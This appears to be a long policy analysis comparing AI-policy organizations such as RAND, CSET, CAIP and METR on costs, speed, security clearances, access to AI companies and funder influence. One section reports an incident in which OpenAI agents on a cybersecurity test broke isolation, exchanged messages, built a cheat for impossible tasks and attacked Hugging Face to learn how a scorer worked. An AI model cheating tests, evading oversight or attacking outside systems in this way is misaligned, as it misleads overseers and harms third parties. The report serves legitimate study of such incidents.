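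RAND probably deserves only part of the credit for this. By 2026 officials had to deal with models that were very good at finding software flaws, and they might have asked for early access even without the 2023 order. The earlier testing agreements probably made early access easier to arrange, because companies and NIST had already worked out how to do it. A donor can reasonably count that as some lasting benefit, but much less than they could have expected from the text of the order.

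### What a year of work costs

A simple but misleading way to compare costs is to divide each organization's money by its staff. Open Philanthropy's initial $55 million for CSET was to cover five years and a planned staff of 35, or about $314,000 per person per year. Schneider gave RAND's 2023 revenue as over $350 million and its staff as nearly 2,000, or about $175,000 per person, which makes RAND look much cheaper.

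| Organization | Money and staff | Dollars per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, as planned in 2019 | $55 million over 5 years; 35 staff | $314,000 |
| CSET, as it grew | $100 million over 7 years; 50 staff | $286,000 |
| RAND, Schneider's figures | $350 million in a year; 2,000 staff | $175,000 |
| RAND, 2025 accounts | $555.7 million in a year; 2,000 staff assumed | $278,000 |
| CAIP | $1.6 million in a year; 10 staff | $160,000 |

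RAND's accounts imply revenue of more than $500 million in 2024, so the $350 million figure may have been a few years old when Schneider used it. With the 2025 accounts and the same number of staff, RAND costs about as much per person as CSET. But the 2025 figure includes large gifts that RAND may spend over several years, and contracts and grants alone come to about $213,000 per person. RAND's actual cost per person for 2025 is probably between $213,000 and $278,000, or a bit higher if the layoffs left it with fewer than 2,000 people.

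The remaining gap doesn't mean much. RAND's average covers everyone on its payroll, including administrators and researchers who study schools or health care, and AI specialists may cost far more. CSET's $55 million had to cover startup costs, and some of it was meant for research grants to outsiders rather than for its own staff. Georgetown provided infrastructure that CSET would otherwise have had to build. RAND's revenue can include money it passes on to subcontractors.

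A donor to RAND pays for particular people's time rather than the average cost of an employee. The donor also pays overhead, which covers buildings, accountants and other shared costs. If overhead were 50 percent of direct costs, a third of every gift would go to it. A new organization has the same kinds of expenses, but its budget lists them as rent and salaries rather than as a percentage. A donor can compare the two fairly by asking each to quote a full price for the same study.

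CAIP was the cheapest per person, and its main product was meetings with congressional staff. It held 406 in just under two years. It probably spent between $2 million and $3.2 million over that time, since it reached its full size only near the end. Dividing all of that spending by the number of meetings gives a cost of roughly $5,000 to $8,000 each, which is an overestimate because the money also paid for a model bill and several public events. That is still a lot for half an hour with an aide, and only three offices are known to have accepted CAIP's edits, though a single edit that became law could easily have justified the whole sum.

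No similar figure exists for RAND and the executive order, and dividing the $5.5 million April gift by one order would not produce a meaningful one. Alstott's recommendations fill about a page and cannot have cost much to write. The expensive part was the years he and Matheny had spent in government learning what officials could use, and taxpayers had already paid for most of that. It is also unclear whether the gift paid for any of Alstott's work on the order.

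A $5 million gift would buy about 16 staff-years at CSET's original rate, 18 at RAND's higher rate and 31 at CAIP's. These differences are not huge, and they are probably smaller than the difference between a good team and a mediocre one.

### What slows each option down

Government contracts are one source of delay at RAND. Matheny told Schneider that federal oversight of contracts had increased a lot since the 1950s, mostly for good reasons, but that it burdened research organizations. A gift avoids most of that delay because no agency has to write a contract, but it is still subject to RAND's own procedures. Matheny also said that a president of an old institution has to be careful about structural changes, because they affect 2,000 people and are hard to undo. Even with money available, RAND has to find specialists. In December 2023 Nevo described his center as among RAND's smallest,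 with a handful of researchers and enough funding to hire more.

Quality review also takes time. RAND describes its process for research publications as "robust and exacting." But Alstott's testimony is labeled as his own opinion, not a research publication, and advice sent privately to the White House presumably didn't have to wait for full review either. So RAND's fastest advice seems to have skipped the review that makes its reports slower but more reliable. The report on model weights, a proper research project, came out months after companies had made their promises on the same subject.

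A new organization can publish as soon as its director approves the text, but it takes longer to reach that point because someone first has to incorporate it, open a bank account, apply for tax status and recruit staff. CAIP took ten months to publish its model bill and about 19 to reach its full size, and the tax authorities had still not approved its partner charity when the money ran out. A host institution can remove much of this work, as Georgetown did for CSET. Horizon's founders avoided some of the delay by starting as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

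A new organization usually needs longer to build a reputation with officials than to complete its legal paperwork. A founder whom officials already know can bring a reputation, but an unknown founder may need several years to earn one. The founder's history therefore matters more than the legal form to a donor in a hurry. If the donor can't find a founder officials know, RAND is the safer choice, because some officials will read a RAND report by someone they have never met.

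### The missing evidence

Dated drafts of section 4 would show what RAND contributed to the order. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail, name everyone who had advised the government on the order and identify staff paid by other organizations. Full public answers would also show whether donors' money supported the work. The Biden White House's records may take longer, because the Presidential Records Act doesn't let the public request them until January 2030 and lets a president keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office.

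A quicker test of whether the access belonged to RAND or to its people is possible now that Matheny and Alstott no longer have recent colleagues running AI policy in the White House. If RAND's advice still gets into federal policy within months, the institution deserves much of the credit. NIST did have a RAND researcher speak at its data center workshop in July 2026, but that was two years after the report he was building on, and a talk is much weaker evidence of influence than a change in policy.

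Funders already hold much of the data needed to estimate typical costs and timing. Coefficient Giving could list, for each of its AI policy grants since 2019, when the money arrived, when the grantee produced something an official could use, and when an official used it. The list would need to include failures and record whether the people involved had worked in government before. Even 30 or 40 grants would be better evidence about speed than one executive order.

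## Credibility, security clearances and access

An analyst without a security clearance cannot join classified discussions, however fast, cheap or well known to officials that analyst is. This is one of the better arguments for RAND, which runs classified war games and has long-term agreements with defense agencies. A nonprofit that opened last year usually cannot get its staff into those discussions because of the rules on access, although the rules allow a few more routes than a founder might expect.

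### How an organization gets a clearance

The US government clears organizations and people separately. An organization needs a facility clearance, which despite its name applies to the organization rather than a building. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an organization cannot apply for its own clearance and needs a federal agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it.

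To get a facility clearance, an organization must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. The responsible security agency, usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) for defense work, examines the organization's structure, legal record and any foreign ownership, control or influence. The organization must exist under US law and be located in the United States. It must also name a senior manager, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats, all of whom need personal clearances. It needs separate approval to store classified papers on its own premises.

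A new nonprofit with $5 million from a donor and no government work cannot start the security clearance process, because a private gift does not create a government requirement for access to classified information. A research grant from a federal agency could be enough if the research required such access, since the rules cover grantees as well as contractors (Federal Register, 2020).

The rule lets an agency sponsor an organization for a clearance while the agency is still choosing a contractor, so the organization doesn't need to have a classified contract already. But some official has to want that particular organization enough to do the paperwork, and few would do it for a group they had never heard of.

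The paperwork for a facility clearance is an obstacle. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 clearance packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a job board for people with clearances. The agency publishes no typical processing time, so a founder cannot promise a donor a clearance by a certain date.

Foreign money could also cause problems for an AI safety group if a single foreign donor provided most of its funding. Foreign donations are not automatically disqualifying, since RAND lists Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, among its supporters. But Tallinn's gifts are a tiny part of RAND's revenue, and gifts of the same size could easily be half the budget of a small nonprofit.

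The security agency can end a facility clearance once the organization no longer needs classified information, so a nonprofit with only one classified contract could lose its clearance when the contract ends. RAND's long-term agreements protect it from this. A small group with a rare skill might do better with a limited clearance, which covers one narrowly defined contract. The agency that wants the work has to explain why the need is compelling and accept the risk in writing.

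### How a person gets a clearance

Individuals cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?* explains that a contractor can sponsor only its own staff, and only if they need access for a classified contract. The employee fills in forms, investigators check the employee's background, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance (adjudication).

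Published waiting times differ widely because they cover different people and different stages. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gives DCSA's figures for contractors' staff, though the site has since published newer ones. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives the average for the whole government. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that this average is a poor guide for contractors because it includes large numbers of military recruits. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government, highlights the time for the investigation alone.

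| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' staff, whole process, October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Contractors' staff, whole process, latest | 197 days | 243 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government, whole process, October to December 2025 | 92 days (first published as 104) | 205 days | Jones |
| Whole government, investigation only, March 2026 | 44 days | 57 days | Performance Accountability Council |

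A contractor's employee now waits 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, including 20 days to get started, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. Investigation times may be the fastest in over a decade, as the council says, but the investigation is less than half of the wait.

All of these numbers are somewhat suspect. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, the Government Accountability Office found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, and that a third of it was off by more than 20 percent. The contractor figures for late 2025 also exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

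A Top Secret clearance now takes about eight months, which is a long time for a donor in a hurry. At that pace, an analyst who started the process on 1 April 2023, in the same month as Open Philanthropy's first large gift to RAND, would have been cleared around 30 November, a month after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An institution can avoid most of that delay for staff who already hold clearances, but new hires at RAND's AI center who needed a first clearance would still have had to wait.

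It's also not clear that RAND needed classified information to contribute to the order. Jeff Alstott gave the Senate his six recommendations in public, and none of them depends on classified information. RAND's work on the order is the best example of its speed, but it is therefore weak evidence for the value of its clearances.

### Getting in without a facility clearance

A new group can hire people who already have clearances, but they may not see classified information in their work for the group until it has its own clearance. A former CIA analyst who joins an uncleared think tank brings a sense of which threats are realistic and contacts among old colleagues, but has no access to current intelligence through the job. The experience and contacts can still be very valuable, as they probably were for CSET.

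Subcontracting is a more direct route. RAND, MITRE or any other cleared contractor can sponsor a smaller organization that it needs for classified work. The smaller organization still has to go through the whole clearance process, but it doesn't have to find an agency willing to sponsor it. Donors could encourage this by paying for joint projects. They already funded Canary, RAND's joint project with METR, though METR's share doesn't obviously require a clearance.

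A single analyst can sometimes avoid needing an organizational clearance by working as a self-employed consultant. The security agency decides when a consultant needs one in addition to a personal clearance.

A nonprofit can also lend an employee to the government through a fellowship or the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The host agency then arranges whatever clearance the job requires. But that access is tied to the government job, and an employee who returns to the nonprofit knowing more is not allowed to share some of what they learned.

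### What a clearance is worth

Some questions about AI are very hard to answer well without classified information, such as how to reach RAND's Security Level 5 against the most capable state hackers. The public record shows how these hackers broke into systems in the past, but governments keep the best current methods secret, including their own. Engineers who have to guess at those methods may spend a lot of money on the wrong defenses.

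When evaluators test whether a model can help with weapons, they need to know the right answers to judge whether the model's answers would work. For nuclear devices, the government classifies a lot of that knowledge. A group without clearances can test whether a model gives detailed and confident answers, but it may not be able to tell whether they are correct.

Clearances also make it easier to get into meetings where officials make decisions. If officials have to remove the classified parts of a discussion before inviting someone without a clearance, they will often find it simpler not to invite that person. Access to these meetings is probably a bigger advantage than access to any particular document.

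The main drawback of a security clearance is that it restricts what an analyst can say afterwards. People who have had access to classified information often have to submit their writing on related subjects for government review before publishing it. Review takes time, and reviewers can remove material. A careful analyst may also avoid repeating facts from newspapers, for fear of confirming them.

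Suppose an analyst sees a classified test in which a model gives a novice working instructions for making a pathogen. The analyst can tell officials who have clearances, but not reporters, the public, or most of the engineers who built the model. A company that opposes regulation can then truthfully say that nobody has published evidence of the danger. This secrecy would seriously handicap an advocacy group like the Center for AI Policy, which needed arguments that congressional aides could repeat to their bosses and to voters. RAND suffers less because many of the people it wants to persuade also have clearances.

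The rule forbids an organization from using its facility clearance in advertising, except in advertisements for jobs that require a clearance.

None of this measures how much officials trust RAND on AI. Clearances let people talk to one another, but officials may well read a think tank's work because they like it or know the author. A survey asking a few hundred federal officials and congressional aides whose AI research they had used in the past year would be cheap, and it would be better evidence than anything RAND or its rivals say about themselves. RAND could also publish how many fellows from its donor-funded training program now work in government and how many of those jobs need a clearance. A donor who values RAND for getting knowledgeable people into classified work should ask for those numbers before renewing a gift.

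### Access to AI companies

The strongest argument for discounting RAND's advantage is that companies held many of the secrets that mattered most in 2026. No federal clearance entitles anyone to see how OpenAI's unreleased models behave, and most of the outsiders who did see it came from independent nonprofits.

METR had the most access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it assess their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also see the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Its home page also lists past work with Amazon, a partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute and technical help for the European AI Office.

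In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR, to investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

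Many agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to cheat. They worked out how to generate the correct answers but believed that an automated scorer would read their logs and disqualify them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never built the check they were worried about. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's own account, reports that the agents needed less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task.

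This is the kind of information a government would want about the risk of losing control of AI systems. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance could not have got it without OpenAI's cooperation. The investigators also published it, so congressional aides, rival companies and the public could read it.

METR's second big project was at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team saw internal data on how Anthropic trains its models, how much computing power it uses and how unreleased models score on tests. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. The speed-up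 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make this criticism because it had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and the data behind it.

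### What the companies held back

Access to a company, like access to classified information, comes with conditions, and these varied a lot between projects.

| Project | What the evaluators saw | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI break-in, August 2026 | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 70,000 messages and files | Any non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anything, and it could block publication |
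| Speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR team based at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Narrow categories fixed in advance |

OpenAI chose the period under investigation. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but the company limited the public version to 30. The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

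They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but they also admitted that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. This unusually frank admission suggests that the findings are reliable but perhaps gently worded.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and thought a law should require it if the companies refused. METR has itself called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents or at least review the companies'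 own investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Anthropic removed more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust, as they would with a RAND study based on classified sources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the report was worth the redactions but wants Congress to use its subpoena power, which neither METR nor RAND has, to get the rest from Anthropic.

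Companies do not always use these powers. Anthropic could have blocked the October review entirely. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that the company redacted nothing and that its feedback before publication changed none of the review's conclusions.

The terms at Anthropic have since improved, at least on paper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the team has six people, with Anthropic's laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require METR to cut certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.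 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

All of this access depends on goodwill. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back, and no law cited in these agreements would stop it. A facility clearance also depends on a contract that an agency can end. But RAND has four FFRDC agreements and would survive losing a client. METR would find it harder to replace OpenAI or Anthropic, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

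RAND should also have an edge in keeping secrets, because anyone who stores classified material has to meet federal security standards. METR (2026) reported two near-misses that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security. Using a company's laptops in its offices reduces the risk, because fewer secrets reach METR's own systems.

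### Who will audit the AI companies?

Demand for this kind of work is about to grow. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies also promised to form internal safety teams by that date and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and doing little else.

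Anthropic wants evaluators to understand frontier models and how tests of those models go wrong. It also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits this description well. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Critics in the same report still see a risk of conflicts of interest, point to the failures of financial auditors and want stronger government oversight.

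METR's rules on money protect its independence but make it hard for the organization to grow. It can't charge the companies for an audit, and it can't take gifts from the Anthropic and OpenAI employees whose new wealth may soon dominate AI philanthropy. Staffing all six companies as METR has staffed Anthropic would take 36 people. At CSET's original cost of $314,000 per person, that comes to about $11 million a year, so a $5 million gift would cover about five months. People who can evaluate frontier models probably cost more.

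Consulting firms do not have this difficulty. Accenture is already one of Anthropic's evaluators and can supply staff quickly. But a firm that charges for audits has a reason to keep the client happy, and consulting firms also want AI companies as business partners. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks. Some of the six companies will probably prefer a paid firm to a nonprofit that insists on publishing.

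RAND could do part of this work through its AI center, which has security specialists and has worked with METR. Some companies may hesitate to show their most valuable secrets to an institution that gets most of its revenue from federal agencies. But the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines, and its members may want auditors who can discuss classified threats with them. RAND's clearances would help most in judging whether a company could keep its models from a foreign intelligence service. METR and Redwood have more relevant experience in judging whether the models themselves are safe, and neither needed a federal sponsor to get it.

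## Who sets the agenda: government sponsors and private donors

RAND might need the Pentagon's permission to audit an AI company. The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018) sets the rules for defense FFRDCs, and some of these rules also cover the other work of parent organizations such as RAND. A parent may work for public bodies and other nonprofits, but sponsors do not normally authorize it to work for profit-making companies. A sponsor can make an exception if the work is not exclusive and benefits the FFRDC.

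METR needs no such permission, but it depends on donors, who can stop funding a subject at any time. A donor choosing between RAND and a new group is therefore also choosing who else can decide which questions researchers study, which findings they publish and what they recommend.

### Which rules cover donor-funded work

The federal purchasing rules on FFRDCs used to be in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The government is rewriting the whole regulation, and the new text, the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, puts these rules in sections 35.401 to 35.409. Crowell's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk* shows that the new sections keep the old headings. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all agencies have already adopted the new text as an interim measure. The council proposed a permanent version of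 Part 35 on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but the proposal gives no date for a final rule.

An FFRDC's written agreement with its sponsor defines its mission. The center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning outside interests that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. Before renewing the agreement, the sponsor must consider whether it still needs the work, whether anyone else could do it, and whether the center has stayed objective and cost-effective. The Department of Defense adds requirements for its own centers, but only some of these requirements affect RAND's donor-funded AI work.

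| Subject | Inside a defense FFRDC | RAND's gift-funded AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | Sponsor approves each one before it goes on contract | No approval of each project, but the work must not duplicate or compete with the FFRDCs' core work |
| Conflicts of interest | Center must have none and must disclose its affairs to the sponsor | Must not create an actual or perceived conflict for an FFRDC |
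| Clients | No commercial work; work from outside the department needs the sponsor's approval | Public bodies and nonprofits allowed, companies not normally |
| Competing for federal contracts | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Allowed, but RAND must not exploit its FFRDCs or their information to win work |
| Periodic review | Full review before each renewal | No review of its own, but the sponsor checks that outside work is not harming the FFRDC |
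| Publication | Agreement must describe how review before publication works | Apparently outside this requirement |

RAND's AI center can use gifts to study a question that no Pentagon official wants answered. Congress limits how many staff-years the Defense Department may buy from its FFRDCs each year, so an official with a new question about AI may have to displace another study. Work funded by gifts does not count toward that limit.

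The words "actual or perceived" give the sponsor wide discretion, though. If newspapers report that a donor is using RAND to promote a policy, a sponsor could say that RAND appears to have a conflict of interest, even if the research is sound. How much this matters depends on the agreements RAND has signed, since the department expects sponsors to adapt the terms to each center. The department's instruction also doesn't govern RAND's homeland security FFRDC.

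To protect academic freedom, universities that run defense FFRDCs are exempt from disclosing their other activities to the Defense Department, although the department can end the relationship if those activities conflict with the center's public purpose. RAND has no such exemption. Georgetown, where CSET is based, is not on the department's list of organizations that run defense FFRDCs, so these rules give the department no say over CSET's other funders.

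RAND also has to check its staff for conflicts of interest. According to GAO's *Federal Research*, a study of the Pentagon's use of five policy research centers, RAND's three defense FFRDCs share one company-wide conflict-of-interest policy. RAND checks staff at the start of each task because they don't know at the beginning of the year which projects they will join. One employee who inherited shares during a project sold them, and another left a project because a spouse did related commercial work. Checks like these should reveal that an AI researcher owns Nvidia shares. They are less likely to reveal that the researcher hopes Coefficient Giving will fund the next project, although GAO's definition of a personal conflict does include other research funding.

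The rules for board members also focus on companies. The Pentagon's *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* bars the department from funding an FFRDC if one of its trustees also sits on the board of a profit-making defense contractor, unless the department has approved a conflict-of-interest policy for the FFRDC's board. The rule would not apply to a trustee who sat on the board of a foundation that gave RAND millions of dollars.

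Most of these safeguards protect the government from companies that might profit from the advice it receives, and they do much less to protect researchers from the government. Pentagon officials even told GAO that a sponsor's control over an FFRDC's business affairs can reduce the risk of conflicts of interest.

### What sponsors reward

Sponsor capture occurs when an institution bends its questions or conclusions toward what its government sponsor wants. This can happen even if the sponsor never edits a report. The officials who commission a study from RAND also rate it afterwards. On the Air Force's form, they were asked to score a project's value from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("very good"). Sponsors summarize such ratings in the review they use to decide whether to renew the agreement. Researchers can presumably expect a low score from an official whose program they recommend canceling.

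GAO describes overwhelmingly positive ratings for two of RAND's centers. Those scores could have come from excellent work or from the centers learning to please their clients. The Air Force's 2015 review highlighted 28 of 207 completed projects as examples of useful work, but RAND itself had collected the examples. The Pentagon was not tracking whether anyone followed the centers' recommendations, though RAND's Air Force center had started keeping its own record.

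Some of RAND's findings were unwelcome. In a 2013 study, RAND told the Pentagon to re-examine the assumptions behind its estimates of weapons' cost and performance. Officials told GAO that the study contributed to changes in policy and training. Sponsors can tolerate criticism, at least when it helps them manage a program better, but it is probably harder to tell them that the program should not exist.

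### RAND in Vietnam

RAND's best-documented case of apparent sponsor capture is its Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Project. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to know why the guerrillas in South Vietnam kept fighting. Two political scientists, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, interviewed prisoners and defectors for RAND. They described a disciplined movement whose members believed they were fighting for their country's independence. Their findings implied that the war would be long and hard to win.

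Leon Gouré then took over the project and focused it more on the effects of bombing and shelling, which greatly interested the Air Force, RAND's oldest client. Gouré told commanders and visiting officials that air power was wearing down the guerrillas' morale, and that villagers often blamed the Viet Cong for bringing attacks on them. The message was popular in Washington, and the project's budget grew. Mai Elliott, who had been an interviewer on the project, tells the story in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010), a history that RAND itself published.

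Some of Gouré's colleagues thought he was choosing the interviews that supported his case. Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, read the same material and concluded that the guerrillas were not about to give up. RAND eventually replaced Gouré. By then, officials had been hearing his optimistic conclusions for a long time, and these had helped support a bombing campaign that did not make the other side give up.

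There is no good evidence that the Air Force ordered this conclusion. The Air Force was not the project's original sponsor, and Gouré seems to have believed what he told officials. Changing the research question probably caused much of the harm. Zasloff and Donnell had asked why people fought, whereas Gouré asked mainly what bombing did to them, and a promising answer brought in more money and attention. The same could happen with AI if a sponsor asked RAND how fast the military could adopt a system and nobody paid for a study of whether it should.

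The case is also about sixty years old, and it partly counts in RAND's favor. RAND employed the people who disagreed with Gouré, kept the interviews and later published an unflattering account. A small organization with one analyst on the subject might have had no skeptic like Kellen, though a skeptic on staff does not help much if officials have already heard the answer they wanted.

### Evidence from nuclear weapons policy

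More recent evidence comes from research on nuclear weapons, where governments and arms manufacturers pay for some of the analysis of their own policies. In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the funding of leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed grant managers and current and former analysts. They found that money from organizations with a stake in nuclear weapons was common and affected analysts' intellectual freedom. Even without instructions from a funder, analysts can avoid a subject or soften a criticism because they expect trouble.

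Interviews are a sensible way to study this, because an analyst who drops an idea usually leaves no record of it. But they cannot establish how often analysts do so. People with a bad experience may be more willing to talk, and a person who has adapted completely to a funder's views may not notice any pressure. The study also did not compare analysts who were alike except for their funding. Some of the association between money and opinion must exist because funders choose people who already agree with them.

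The findings should not transfer unchanged to RAND's AI work, because a missile company earns more if governments buy missiles, whereas Good Ventures doesn't earn more if governments worry about AI. But a foundation can have strong beliefs, and an analyst who depends on its money has much the same reason to avoid annoying it as one funded by a missile company. Pelopidas's own research program at Sciences Po in Paris refuses money both from parties with a stake in nuclear weapons and from anti-nuclear campaigners. An AI policy group with a similar rule, refusing money from companies, governments and people worried about AI, would have very few potential donors.

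### When Good Ventures changed its mind

Donor capture occurs when an organization similarly shifts its work toward what a private donor wants. Independent AI safety organizations aren't subject to a government sponsor's ratings and approvals, but many depend on Good Ventures, whose priorities changed quickly in 2024.

That June, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas, some related to AI, that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default and declined to fund research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Open Philanthropy apologized to the grantees for the surprise and said that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

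Moskovitz also gave reasons that were not financial. He explained that every cause took some of his energy, including the effort of defending it, and that this was harder when he was not convinced of the cause. He also mentioned anxiety about retribution for the foundation's political work. He hoped that donors who felt strongly about the abandoned areas would take them over. These are reasonable concerns for a donor, but they mean that a grantee could do good work and still lose its funding because the donor found the work tiring to defend.

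One critic, whose own projects had lost Open Philanthropy's support, argued that the decisions had made the funder's staff more cautious. Moskovitz acknowledged a chilling effect, said he had not intended it and offered to try to reduce it. His admission, unusual for a donor, suggests that a funder can change people's behavior without asking them to.

Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. In late 2024 the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance program said the boundary was fuzzy and might move. Good Ventures still supported plenty of work with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships. Other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, for conservative groups working on catastrophic risks, but the program had found few groups it thought were good enough.

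Critics doubted that this solved the problem. Someone deciding whether to start a conservative AI policy group would have known that the largest foundation in the field might refuse to fund it, which could explain some of the shortage of good applicants. One critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. The program's head said the estimate was wrong, especially for AI governance, but did not give another figure.

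On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures was now open to work on the moral status of AI and to a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants, which it would consider case by case. The next day, Open Philanthropy published its appeal for more AI safety funders, now on Coefficient Giving's website, which still warned that some conservative groups might not be a good fit for Good Ventures. The two statements are compatible, but they left it unclear whether a founder of such a group should apply.

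Good Ventures influenced which organizations could exist and which subjects they could afford to study, but none of this shows that it told a grantee to change a finding. That influence can matter more than editing a report, because an organization that never opens can't publish anything. The Center for AI Policy had to close when several funders declined to support it. RAND would have survived the same refusals, though some of its AI programs might not have.

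A government sponsor has more formal power over a center than a foundation has over a grantee, but it has more obligations. Before ending its support for an FFRDC, it has to review the center, tell the other agencies that use it and give them a chance to take over as sponsor. Good Ventures had no similar duty to its grantees.

### One president's discretion

Sponsors' agreements set the missions of RAND's FFRDCs, and a new president of RAND inherits those missions. The discretionary gifts to Jason Matheny do not seem to give the AI programs similar protection. A successor who preferred work on missile defense could spend every existing gift as promised and still let the AI programs shrink as the money ran out.

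The donor could then end up with more influence than before. If it did not know the successor, it might offer a series of project grants, each with an agreed question. This would protect the AI work from the new president but limit RAND's freedom to choose that work. Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET after Matheny left, but another center might lose its funding when its leader leaves.

### The biological weapons study

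If funders control what organizations conclude, organizations should rarely publish findings their funders would dislike. RAND's early research on AI and biological weapons is a useful test. Open Philanthropy, one of RAND's funders, was worried that AI could help someone start a pandemic. In January 2024, RAND published a study that found the AI models of the time made no measurable difference.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked teams of three to play the role of attackers planning a biological attack. The main comparison had 12 teams working on four scenarios. For each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and two others could also use one of two language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Experts then scored the plans on a nine-point scale for biological and operational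 feasibility.

The plans made with a language model scored about the same as the others, with no statistically significant differences. The experts found serious flaws in both kinds of plan. An additional team skilled at getting around the models' safeguards did notably well, but the researchers attributed this to its careful reading of scientific papers rather than to help from the model.

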